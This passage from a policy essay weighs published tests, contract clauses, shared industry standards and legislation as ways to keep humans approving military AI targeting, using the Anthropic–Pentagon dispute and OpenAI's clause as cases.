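Anthropic could have published the test that Claude would have to pass, such as a maximum rate of wrongful attacks on each protected category in hidden scenarios graded by a government office. A published test would probably not have satisfied Hegseth, who objected to any limit beyond the law, but it would have been harder to dismiss as ideology, and it would have restrained Anthropic too. Other suppliers' models could have taken the same test, and if they had failed, the Pentagon would have had to explain why it was buying them for this purpose.

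#### Contract terms

A stronger version of OpenAI's clause would state the limit instead of referring to Pentagon policy. It could require a person to approve each target, name the tests that must be passed before that requirement ends, and prevent either side from changing the clause alone. It should also give someone access to records of how the military uses the model, access Anthropic never had.

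Contracts have two weaknesses that better drafting can't remove. Only the parties can enforce them, and they often do so in secret. A supplier's main remedy is to stop supplying, which a customer with three other suppliers can tolerate.

#### Common standards

If every supplier insisted on the same limit, the Pentagon could not escape it by switching suppliers. A common limit has some support inside the industry. OpenAI says that several other laboratories generally share its red lines, and employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

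But competitors who agree among themselves to refuse a customer's terms risk breaking antitrust law. A single company that accepted "all lawful uses" would also defeat a shared standard, as would a capable model that anyone can download. OpenAI tried a safer route when it asked the Pentagon to offer OpenAI's terms to every AI company. Getting the buyer's agreement reduces the legal risk, but the standard will then be no stricter than the Pentagon wants.

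#### Statute

A law would apply to the Pentagon whichever model it bought. It would also limit what the Pentagon could do under the contract terms it already insists on, which allow "all lawful uses." If Congress required a person to approve each target until an independent test office had certified a weapon, an autonomous attack with an uncertified weapon would no longer be lawful. OpenAI's clause would also become stricter when the law took effect, because it forbids the models to direct weapons wherever the law requires human control.

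A statute is slow to pass and can be as vague as a company's promise. A president may also find a way around it, as happened with cluster munition transfers. But a president who waives a law usually has to tell Congress why, while the Pentagon could replace Anthropic without explaining to anyone why the next model was reliable enough.
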